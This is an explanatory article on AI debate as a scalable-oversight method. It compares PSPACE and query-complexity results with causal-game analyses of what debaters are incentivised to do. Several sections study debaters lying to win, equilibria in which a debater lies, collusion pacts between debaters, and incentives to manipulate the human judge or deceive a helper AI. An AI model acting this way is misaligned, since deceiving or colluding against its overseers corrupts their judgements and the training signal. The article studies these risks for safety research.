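# Complexity-theoretic guarantees for AI debate compared with causal-game analyses of debaters' incentives

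## AI debate, and the two ways of analysing it

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot find or check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that the judge could be much weaker than the debaters, because people can often recognise a flaw in an argument once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

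Researchers have analysed AI debate in two ways. Some use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to prove theorems about which questions a debate can settle. Others draw the interaction as a causal graph that includes decisions and rewards, and ask which parts of it each participant could gain by influencing.

### A debate about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would probably side with Bob, since Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no rebuttal, she resigns and Bob wins.

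The judge in this story could have felt sure after two statements and sure of the opposite after three. The debate therefore stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready.

A debate protocol specifies who says what and when, what the judge checks, and how the rewards work.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
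3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge might be given an instruction such as "the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing". But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater who wins by persuading the judge of something false gets the same reward as an honest winner. After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer, so the debate serves mainly to produce a training signal.

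If Alice responds to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. This rule would be odd in a human conversation, but Irving and colleagues are interested in what happens once training has converged and both sides open with the best answer they have. The full reason for an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too big to show to anyone. A single debate follows one path down that tree. If strong players chose the path, each trying to defeat the other, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them.

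All of this depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two agents competed to influence an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

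### What a complexity guarantee promises

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of asking whether a number is prime, for every whole number. Theorists care most about how fast the work grows as the questions get longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n² by four but squares 2ⁿ, so algorithms that take 2ⁿ steps soon become impractical as n grows.

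P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone has a fast way to find the proof. Lance Fortnow illustrates the gap in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, with a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a checker has 44,850 pairs to look up, which is trivial. Finding the list is another matter. Even in a network of only 1,000 people there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of that size, and nobody knows a method that does much better than trying them all. (In the general problem the size of the group is part of the question.)

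PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, with no limit on time. Because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time, it can do a very long computation with little memory. For example, suppose a program has to determine whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. It can play through every possible continuation one after another, storing only the line it is currently examining, although the run might take impractically long.

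Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do. Anthropic released a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted the following month, Fortnow described P versus NP as still open and judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that hard problems in NP need fully exponential time, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Whether P and PSPACE differ matters for debate because a theorem about PSPACE is interesting only if PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, a judge limited to polynomial time could in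 principle answer every question in PSPACE without any debaters.

To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a verifier, H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. The debaters may have any amount of computing power. On its own, H can answer the questions in P. If one AI system may give H a single piece of evidence, such as the list of 300 names, H can confirm the "yes" answers to questions in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that with two opposed debaters, and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers any question in PSPACE.

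A complexity-theoretic guarantee for debate has two parts. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a correct answer does well against every opponent. Soundness means that a debater defending a wrong answer does badly against a suitable honest opponent.

The friendship network shows why both halves are needed and what "suitable" means. Suppose Alice asserts that no group of 300 mutual friends exists. She has no short proof, since a list of names can only establish that a group exists. In a debate, Bob can reply with 300 names, and H only has to check the pairs, not search for a group. If Alice is right, every list Bob could produce contains two people who are not friends, so she wins whatever he does, which is completeness. If Alice is wrong, some list passes the check and Bob wins by naming it, which is soundness, but this holds only if Bob can find the list.

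### What a causal game represents

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of arrows without loops, with three kinds of nodes. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses.

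One of their examples has three nodes. A recommendation system decides whether to show a user political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect how often the user clicks, which is the system's utility. The graph has an arrow for each of these three effects. No information link enters the decision, so the system chooses without observing anything about the user.

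The graph contains no numbers. Those belong to the parameterisation, the particular functions and probabilities attached to the nodes. Suppose that an apolitical post never changes anyone's opinion and gets a click half the time. A political post polarises the user with probability 0.5. Polarised users click on it with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.3. A political post then earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 clicks on average, compared with 0.5 for an apolitical post, so the system does best by showing political posts. If political posts polarise users with probability 0.1 instead, the average drops to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the system does best by showing apolitical posts, even though the graph is the same.

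The graph is informative even without the probabilities. If nothing connected the user's opinion to clicks, no choice of probabilities could make it worthwhile to shift that opinion for the sake of clicks. With the arrow in place, only some choices would. Incentive analysis of the kind in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) relies on the structure of the interaction rather than its exact probabilities. Its findings therefore apply to every situation with the same structure, but a finding that an incentive is possible does not establish that a given system has it.

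A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces the idea with a job-market example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system observes the worker's education but not temperament, so the graph has an information link to the hiring decision from education and none from temperament. The worker gains 5 from a job, but a hard worker loses 1 by going to university and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

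A decision rule specifies the probability with which an agent takes each option at a decision, given what it observes. An agent's policy is the set of rules for all its decisions. Once every agent has a policy, we can calculate each agent's expected utility, which is its average payoff over the possible outcomes of chance. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, the hard-working ones all go to university and the others don't, and the firm hires all graduates and nobody else. The worker's expected utility is then ½ × (5 − 1) + ½ × 0 = 2, and the firm's is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

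### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

The arrangement suits the firm, but it would not last, because a lazy worker who went to university would get 5 − 2 = 3 instead of nothing. These policies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

However, it is a Nash equilibrium for every worker to go to university and the firm to hire only graduates. A worker of either kind who skipped university would lose the job. The firm expects ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 from hiring a graduate and would expect −0.5 from rejecting one, so it has no reason to change either. It is also a Nash equilibrium for nobody to go to university and the firm to hire everyone, and the definition does not select between the two. In this second equilibrium, the firm still expects 0.5, and the workers save the cost of their degrees.

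The order in which players commit sometimes matters. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses a game of deterrence as an example. One side threatens to retaliate if attacked, and either means it or is bluffing. Its adversary attacks or holds back. In each cell below, the deterrer's payoff comes first.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
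| Deterrer means it | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the two sides choose at the same moment, there are two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the deterrer means it and the adversary holds back. In the other, the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary attacks. (In a third, each side takes its dangerous option with probability 1 in 1,000.)

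Suppose the deterrer commits first and the adversary sees the commitment. If the deterrer commits to retaliation, the adversary's best reply is to hold back, and the deterrer gets 1. If it commits to bluffing, the adversary attacks, and the deterrer gets −1. The deterrer therefore commits to retaliation, and the game ends in the top right cell. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower chooses its best response. The deterrer benefits from leading here, because if the adversary had committed first to an attack, the deterrer's best reply would have been to back down, and the game would have ended in the bottom left cell.

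Order has this effect because the deterrence game is not zero-sum, since both sides can lose 1,000 at once. In a finite two-player zero-sum game where a leader may also commit to a random mixture of actions, the two kinds of equilibrium give each player the same expected payoff. It is therefore worth checking whether a debate protocol keeps its rewards zero-sum.

### Three questions to ask of any result about debate

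The founding papers of the two lines of work overlap little. Irving and colleagues reason about complexity classes and equilibria and draw no causal graph. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) surveys safety proposals and covers debate in one short section, with a diagram but no complexity classes.

The two lines of work use "sound" and "complete" differently. In *Agent Incentives*, a graphical test is "sound" if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no parameterisation of the graph has that incentive. It is "complete" if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one parameterisation has it. Neither property concerns honest debaters or correct answers. From here on, completeness and soundness always refer to debates.

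Results expressed in such different terms are hard to compare directly, but each depends on assumptions, explicit or implicit, about the same three matters.

The 2018 theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm chosen to fit the problem and that it makes no mistakes. In a causal game, the modeller can represent the judge as a chance node and give it any pattern of verdicts, including a badly biased one.

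Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a causal influence diagram, a policy is optimal if it has the highest expected utility, however much computation it takes to find. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what a real agent can work out, do not feature prominently in this kind of analysis.

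Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters reach a Nash equilibrium. They use this term rather than "optimal play" because some versions of debate have simultaneous turns, and because a model of limited capacity may play a fully visible game as though part of it were hidden. They also hope, but have not shown, that self-play training will find an approximate equilibrium and stay there. They worry that the debaters will instead cycle, learning to be honest, forgetting how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then losing to the next dishonest opponent that emerges in training.

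## The PSPACE theorem: a limited judge and unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time verifier H such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer to every instance of the problem. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Most of the proof consists of rewriting a debate as a logical formula.

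### From statements to a formula

Without debaters, the answer to a question q is simply H(q), which covers the problems in P. Now let Alice make one statement, x, before H decides. Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all", so Alice can win if and only if

∃x H(q, x).

The problems of this form make up NP, and x is the short proof. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that survives every reply. She can win if and only if

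∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

For example, suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly 300 members. Alice names 300 people, and Bob names 301. H checks every pair on both lists, and sides with Alice if every pair on her list are friends and at least one pair on Bob's list are not. Alice's list alone would not be enough, because it cannot rule out a larger group.

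Each further statement puts another ∃ or ∀ in front of H. A fixed number of statements gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems of this form are exactly those in PSPACE.

Optimal play gives the right answer. If the formula is true, Alice can pick a value at each ∃ that keeps the rest true, and at each ∀ the rest stays true whatever Bob picks. When the statements run out, H returns true and Alice wins. If the formula is false, no pick of Alice's can make it true, and Bob always has a pick that keeps it false, so Bob wins. Completeness and soundness both follow, as long as the player defending the correct answer can find the right pick each time.

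The last step, which Irving and colleagues take from a textbook, is to write an arbitrary PSPACE problem as such a formula. The idea is to keep cutting a long computation in half, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Suppose a program answers the question using s bits of memory. The memory has at most 2ˢ possible states, and a program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so any run that ends does so within 2ˢ steps. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice states the contents at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After s rounds one step is left, and H checks whether the program would take it. With s = 100, a hundred rounds are enough for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps.

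Debates of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE either, because a program can search through all the transcripts with little memory, just as it can with games of Go. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits both directions of the equivalence to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976. The new contribution in 2018 was therefore the proposal to use this mathematics for training AI systems.

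### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle a count far too large for the verifier to make. For example, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She correctly reports four from 0 to 7, but she reports three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

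| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

In each row, the verifier checks that Alice's two numbers add up to the count she is defending. After four splits she is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The verifier tests 15, finds that it equals 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

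Alice could have put her extra prime elsewhere, at 9 for instance, but Bob could still have found it. If her total is wrong and her counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts is wrong, so Bob can follow the error through each split down to a single number. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, every path would have ended in a true statement about one number, and Bob could not have won.

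For numbers of up to n bits, the debate needs n splits. With n = 100, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, but the verifier does only 100 additions and tests one number. The best direct-counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues could cite in 2018 takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ here.

### Where the assumptions enter

Suppose Bob cannot count primes and disputes the range from 0 to 7 by mistake. Alice's count there is correct, so she can defend it down to the last number and win the debate with a false total of seven. To choose the right half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and in a 100-bit range that is about as hard as the original question. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can work this out. In the general proof, an honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023)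 reduce this to polynomially many with new protocols.

The verifier has much less to do, but it must correctly answer the small question that ends the debate. If it mistook 15 for a prime, Alice would win with her count of seven primes. In a larger range, she could search for a number that the verifier mistakes for a prime and claim it as the extra one.

The theorem also covers only players who never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters who play almost optimally will still try to be honest, even if they sometimes miss arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

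Randomness causes a separate difficulty. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise herself so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem holds again. Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic agents could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic.

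### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The theorem establishes that a refutation of a lie exists and that it wins if Bob finds it. It does not prove the central claim in *AI safety via debate*, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power and so does not compare the effort each side needs. A later result, described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, does compare the computation each side needs and shows that lying is harder, provided that the computation under debate breaks down into steps a human can judge.

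Irving and colleagues tested the central claim informally, with people in all three roles. The two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. The debaters could say anything they liked, but each could also reveal one pixel, and had to do so truthfully. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, answers that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

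The honest player tended to win. People find it hard to construct a detailed lie, so Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar. The honest player's wins are some evidence for the claim, but they may be partly due to the limits of human liars, which a capable AI system might not share.

The theorem guarantees the right verdict but does not constrain what the loser says. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, but this does not follow from the theorem. In the primes example, suppose Alice truthfully says six and has a true count ready for every range. The rules fix Bob's side, so he will lose whatever he does. Even if his strategy is to dispute a count he knows is correct, he gains nothing by changing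 it, and Alice gains nothing by changing hers because she is already winning. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which Bob lies.

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters don't have to take opposite sides, so Bob could avoid this position by giving the same answer as Alice. Whether he would depends on how the judge chooses between two debaters who agree. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assigns "yes" to one player and "no" to the other.

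### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the one machine-learning experiment in the original paper used pixels in place of arguments. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They had no debaters that could reason better than the judge, so they gave the debaters more information instead. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed.

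Irving and colleagues trained one judge to recognise digits from six random non-black pixels and another to do so from four, then kept both fixed. In each debate, one player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both players named their digits first, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

A tree search, rather than a trained model, chose the players' moves. For each move, it ran 10,000 trial continuations and scored the outcomes with the judge. It played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. The accuracies already quoted, 88.9 per cent with six pixels and 85.2 with four, are the honest player's win rates in these games. The lower figures, 59.4 and 48.2, are the judges' accuracies on random pixels.

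Much of this gain came from requiring the liar to name a digit in advance. Irving and colleagues also ran a version without this requirement, in which the liar won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This version is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. By that comparison, debate improved accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four.

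The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only non-black pixels. If black pixels had been allowed, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

Play in the experiment was probably near optimal, as the theorem assumes, because the search had full access to the judge and could look for the best moves directly. But the theorem also assumes a reliable judge, and this one was fallible: with six pixels, the liar won 11.1 per cent of the time. The honest player also had an easier job than in an ordinary argument, because neither side could misreport the pixels.

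### How much the verifier has to read

A polynomial-time verifier may still have to read the whole debate, which could be very slow for a person. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that the theorem still holds if the judge can look at only a few neighbouring statements at a time. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little reading is enough. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide every debate correctly. This number includes bits read from both the question and the transcript, however long the debate is, and the verifier can choose where to look next based on what it has read.

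The main tool is cross-examination, in which the debaters take over most of the verifier's work. The original verifier can be represented as a circuit of m logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if its value means he has won. The new verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes about log₂ m bits, and then three more bits: the value Alice wrote for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

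A polynomial-time verifier has a circuit with at most nᶜ gates, where n is the length of the question and c is a constant. The pointer therefore takes at most c × log₂ n bits, so logarithmically many queries are enough for any problem in PSPACE. The constant c matters in practice, though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, which is log₂ n alone. If the circuit had n² gates, their method would take 43 queries.

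No protocol can do much better. Across all its possible runs, a verifier that reads k bits per run can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions, even if it chooses each position based on the bits it has already read. When the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the verifier must be able to reach every one of them, so k must be at least log₂ n. If the verifier can flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time, this bound drops by only three bits.

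The full theorem is that the problems with logarithmic query complexity are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives advice, a string of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The advice is needed because the definition of query complexity allows a different verifier for each length and does not require a single algorithm that produces them all. For example, if all questions of the same length have the same answer, then for each length there is a verifier that reads nothing and returns that answer, even if no algorithm can compute the answer for every length.

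In the proof, the advice is a look-up table for the verifier. For each sequence of bits the verifier might have read so far, the table lists the next position to read or, at the end, the verdict. Because the verifier makes only logarithmically many queries, the table has only polynomially many rows. It therefore lists only polynomially many positions, so the debaters can skip all other rounds and keep the debate to polynomial length.

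In an older result, the verifier reads even less of the transcript. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the verifier flips logarithmically many coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. If the right answer is "yes" and Alice plays well, she always wins, but if it is "no", the verifier may still side with her up to half the time. Ten independent checks of the same debate would reduce that to less than one in a thousand. The constant number of bits is compatible with the logarithmic lower bound because it includes only bits of the debate, not the bits of the question that the verifier reads.

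Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their result as strong theoretical support for debate as a way to save human time. But cross-examination depends on everyone knowing the verifier's circuit, and Alice cannot write out a person's judgement as a circuit. They list as an open problem how many queries a debate needs when the verifier has to consult a human about values. They also leave open what happens when the verifier is an opaque system such as a large language model, and when the debaters have limited computing power.

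## The influence diagram of debate and what it says about incentives

The causal approach starts from the same rules of debate as the PSPACE theorem but leaves open how the judge decides and how hard it is to find a good argument. It records who observes what, what can influence what, and where the rewards come from. In their 2019 survey of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues represent debate with four kinds of node: the user's question Q, each system's statements, the user's judgement J, and the rewards R₁ and R₂. Each statement is a decision by the system that makes it, each reward is one system's utility, and J belongs to neither system.

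### The arrows, present and missing

In an example debate, Alice and Bob each make two statements, in the order A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂, with Alice going first. The influence diagram has arrows from the judgement to the rewards, because the rewards depend on it. The other arrows follow from the rules that Irving and colleagues set.

| Arrow | What it claims | What removing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Q to every statement | Both debaters know the question | A debater argues without knowing what the user asked |
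| Each statement to every later one | A debater hears and remembers everything said so far | The debaters speak at the same moment, or one of them forgets |
| Q to J | The judge knows the question | The judge has to guess it from the statements |
| Every statement to J | Any part of the debate can affect the verdict | A statement can sway the judge only through the replies to it |
| J to R₁ and R₂ | The verdict affects what each debater earns | A debater has nothing to gain from the verdict |

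An arrow in an influence diagram shows only that influence is possible. By the standard in the 2019 survey, a graph should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. If a verifier reads only 23 bits of a debate, the diagram still needs an arrow to it from every statement it might read, even though it reads almost none of them in any one debate.

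A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one. No arrow runs directly from a statement to a reward, so for a given verdict Alice gets the same reward regardless of how well or how long she argued. No arrow runs from J back to a statement, so the judge never interrupts, and no debater learns the verdict while it can still make a statement.

The graph doesn't show the zero-sum rule, because the rule concerns the values of R₁ and R₂. The same graph can therefore describe a debate that punishes collusion or one that invites it. For example, the designer could reward both debaters whenever both answers look good, without changing any arrows. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) warns that such rewards would encourage a pact of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

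The debate diagram also has no node for the true answer. The survey's diagram of ordinary supervised learning has something close to one, a node for the correct label, which exists independently of the system's answer and helps determine its reward. Everitt and colleagues turn to debate for questions where nobody can look up the label in time. Their example is a user who wants advice that will leave the Earth with a healthy climate in 100 years. The user could follow the advice for a century and then reward the system, but this would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime. In a debate, the reward arrives as soon as the user picks a winner, but it depends on what the user concludes, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer may be wrong. The diagram would need at least one more node, for the truth itself, to distinguish an incentive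 to convince the judge of a truth from an incentive to convince the judge of a falsehood.

### Testing for incentives without any numbers

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove two graphical tests relevant to debate, both for a single agent making a single decision. One test is for what the agent might use its decision to influence, and the other is for what it would benefit from knowing before it decides.

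An agent has a reason to influence a variable only if doing so is both useful and possible. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would gain a great deal from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. The definition of an instrumental control incentive combines the two conditions. Suppose the agent makes its optimal decision, but one variable, X, takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other option, d. Everything else responds to the actual decision. If, for every optimal policy, some choice of d makes a difference to expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

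E[U with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes before deciding.

In the first version of the recommendation system described earlier, the best policy was to show political posts, for an average of 0.55 clicks. If users saw a political post but kept the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, none of them would become polarised, and the average would drop to 0.3, the click rate of unpolarised users. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

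The graphical test does not require this arithmetic. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive is present under at least one parameterisation of the graph.

X has value of information if the agent could do better by observing X before deciding. X must not be downstream of the decision, because an agent can't observe the consequences of a choice it has yet to make. The test is to add an information link from X to the decision, then check whether X could still provide information about the utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If not, observing X has no value.

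The formal term for "carrying news" is d-connection. Information can flow along a path of arrows, in either direction, unless something blocks it. A known variable blocks a path when it lies in the middle of a chain of causes or is a common cause of its two neighbours. A common effect blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. If every path between X and the utility is blocked, the value of information is zero.

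*Agent Incentives* applies this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The graph admits positive value of information for the school but not for gender or race. Race adds nothing once the predictor knows the school, but it can become valuable if the university hides the school from the predictor.

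### "For every" and "for some"

The control test gives a much stronger result when it finds no path from the decision through X to utility than when it finds one. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged. This holds for every parameterisation, so an incentive to control X is impossible.

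If such a path exists, the proof needs only one parameterisation with the incentive, and it can be very artificial. In the one constructed in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), the agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. If X had instead taken the value it would have under a choice of 0, utility would have been 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In a debate, this construction could amount to a judge who declares Alice the winner whenever she says a particular word.

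With more realistic numbers, there may be no incentive. In the other version of the recommendation example, the best policy was to show apolitical posts. If polarised users click on these as often as everyone else does, changing users' opinions to those a political post would have produced doesn't affect clicks. The incentive is then absent even though the graph still has a path from posts through opinions to clicks. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits one.

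The restriction to a single decision matters because Alice has two decisions even in this short version of debate. Carey extends the negative half of the control test to agents with several decisions by treating all but one of them as chance nodes. If the path is missing, the agent has no instrumental control incentive at the remaining decision, whatever it does at the others. This holds because a policy for the other decisions just supplies more functions for the graph, and the single-decision result already covers every choice of functions.

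The positive half depends on what the agent does in its other decisions. In Carey's example, an agent has to enter 9 and then 9 to open a combination lock. If it enters the first digit correctly, it has a reason to control the second digit the lock registers. If it enters 8 first, it no longer has that reason, because nothing it does afterwards can open the lock. A debater who opens with a hopeless answer may be in the same position for the rest of the debate. For graphs with several decisions, researchers have a full test for the value of information only when the graphs satisfy a condition called sufficient recall. Carey's thesis takes a step towards a more general test.

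All these results are about one agent, so to apply them to Alice we have to hold Bob's policy fixed, which turns his statements into chance nodes. Carey leaves the full multi-agent case open, partly because one player's policy may respond to another's in ways that the arrows don't show.

### What a debater gains by moving the verdict

With Bob's policy fixed, each of Alice's statements has an arrow to the verdict J, and J has an arrow to R₁. Under the test, Alice can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the verdict.

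In this graph, the verdict J is the only variable with an arrow into Alice's reward R₁, so if J takes the value it would have had under a different statement, R₁ does too. Alice therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict exactly when some other statement would have given her a different expected reward. Bob had no such incentive in the debate about primes when all of Alice's counts were true, because nothing he could say would have changed his expected reward.

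In the holiday debate, suppose Alice wins with probability 0.7 if she says that the passport won't arrive in time, and with probability 0.4 if she says that Bali is crowded. She has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict, and a capable debater will mention the passport. But the probabilities could be the same whether the passport claim is true or is a lie that the judge can't check and Bob fails to answer. The analysis predicts that Alice will choose her words for their effect on the judge, but not whether she will be honest.

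Everitt and colleagues warn in *Agent Incentives* that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. This is a serious limitation for debate, because the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is a comparison. Assessing it requires knowing how much a debater gains from its best lie against a good opponent and how much from its best honest argument, and both depend on the parameterisation.

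In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the control test to scalable oversight, in which a helper AI advises a human on what feedback to give another system. They count debate as one such scheme. The system's behaviour can influence the human's preferences, which affect the feedback. The helper may make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove this path, so the graph still admits an incentive to manipulate the human. It also admits a new incentive to deceive the helper.

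The 2019 diagram of debate has no separate node for the judge's preferences. Its node J covers everything between hearing the debate and naming a winner. If we split J into what the judge believes, how the judge feels and whom the judge picks, the test can also admit incentives on the beliefs and feelings. The survey leaves it to the modeller to trade off detail against a clear overall picture. A diagram with few nodes may therefore look reassuring only because it leaves out the variable we are worried about.

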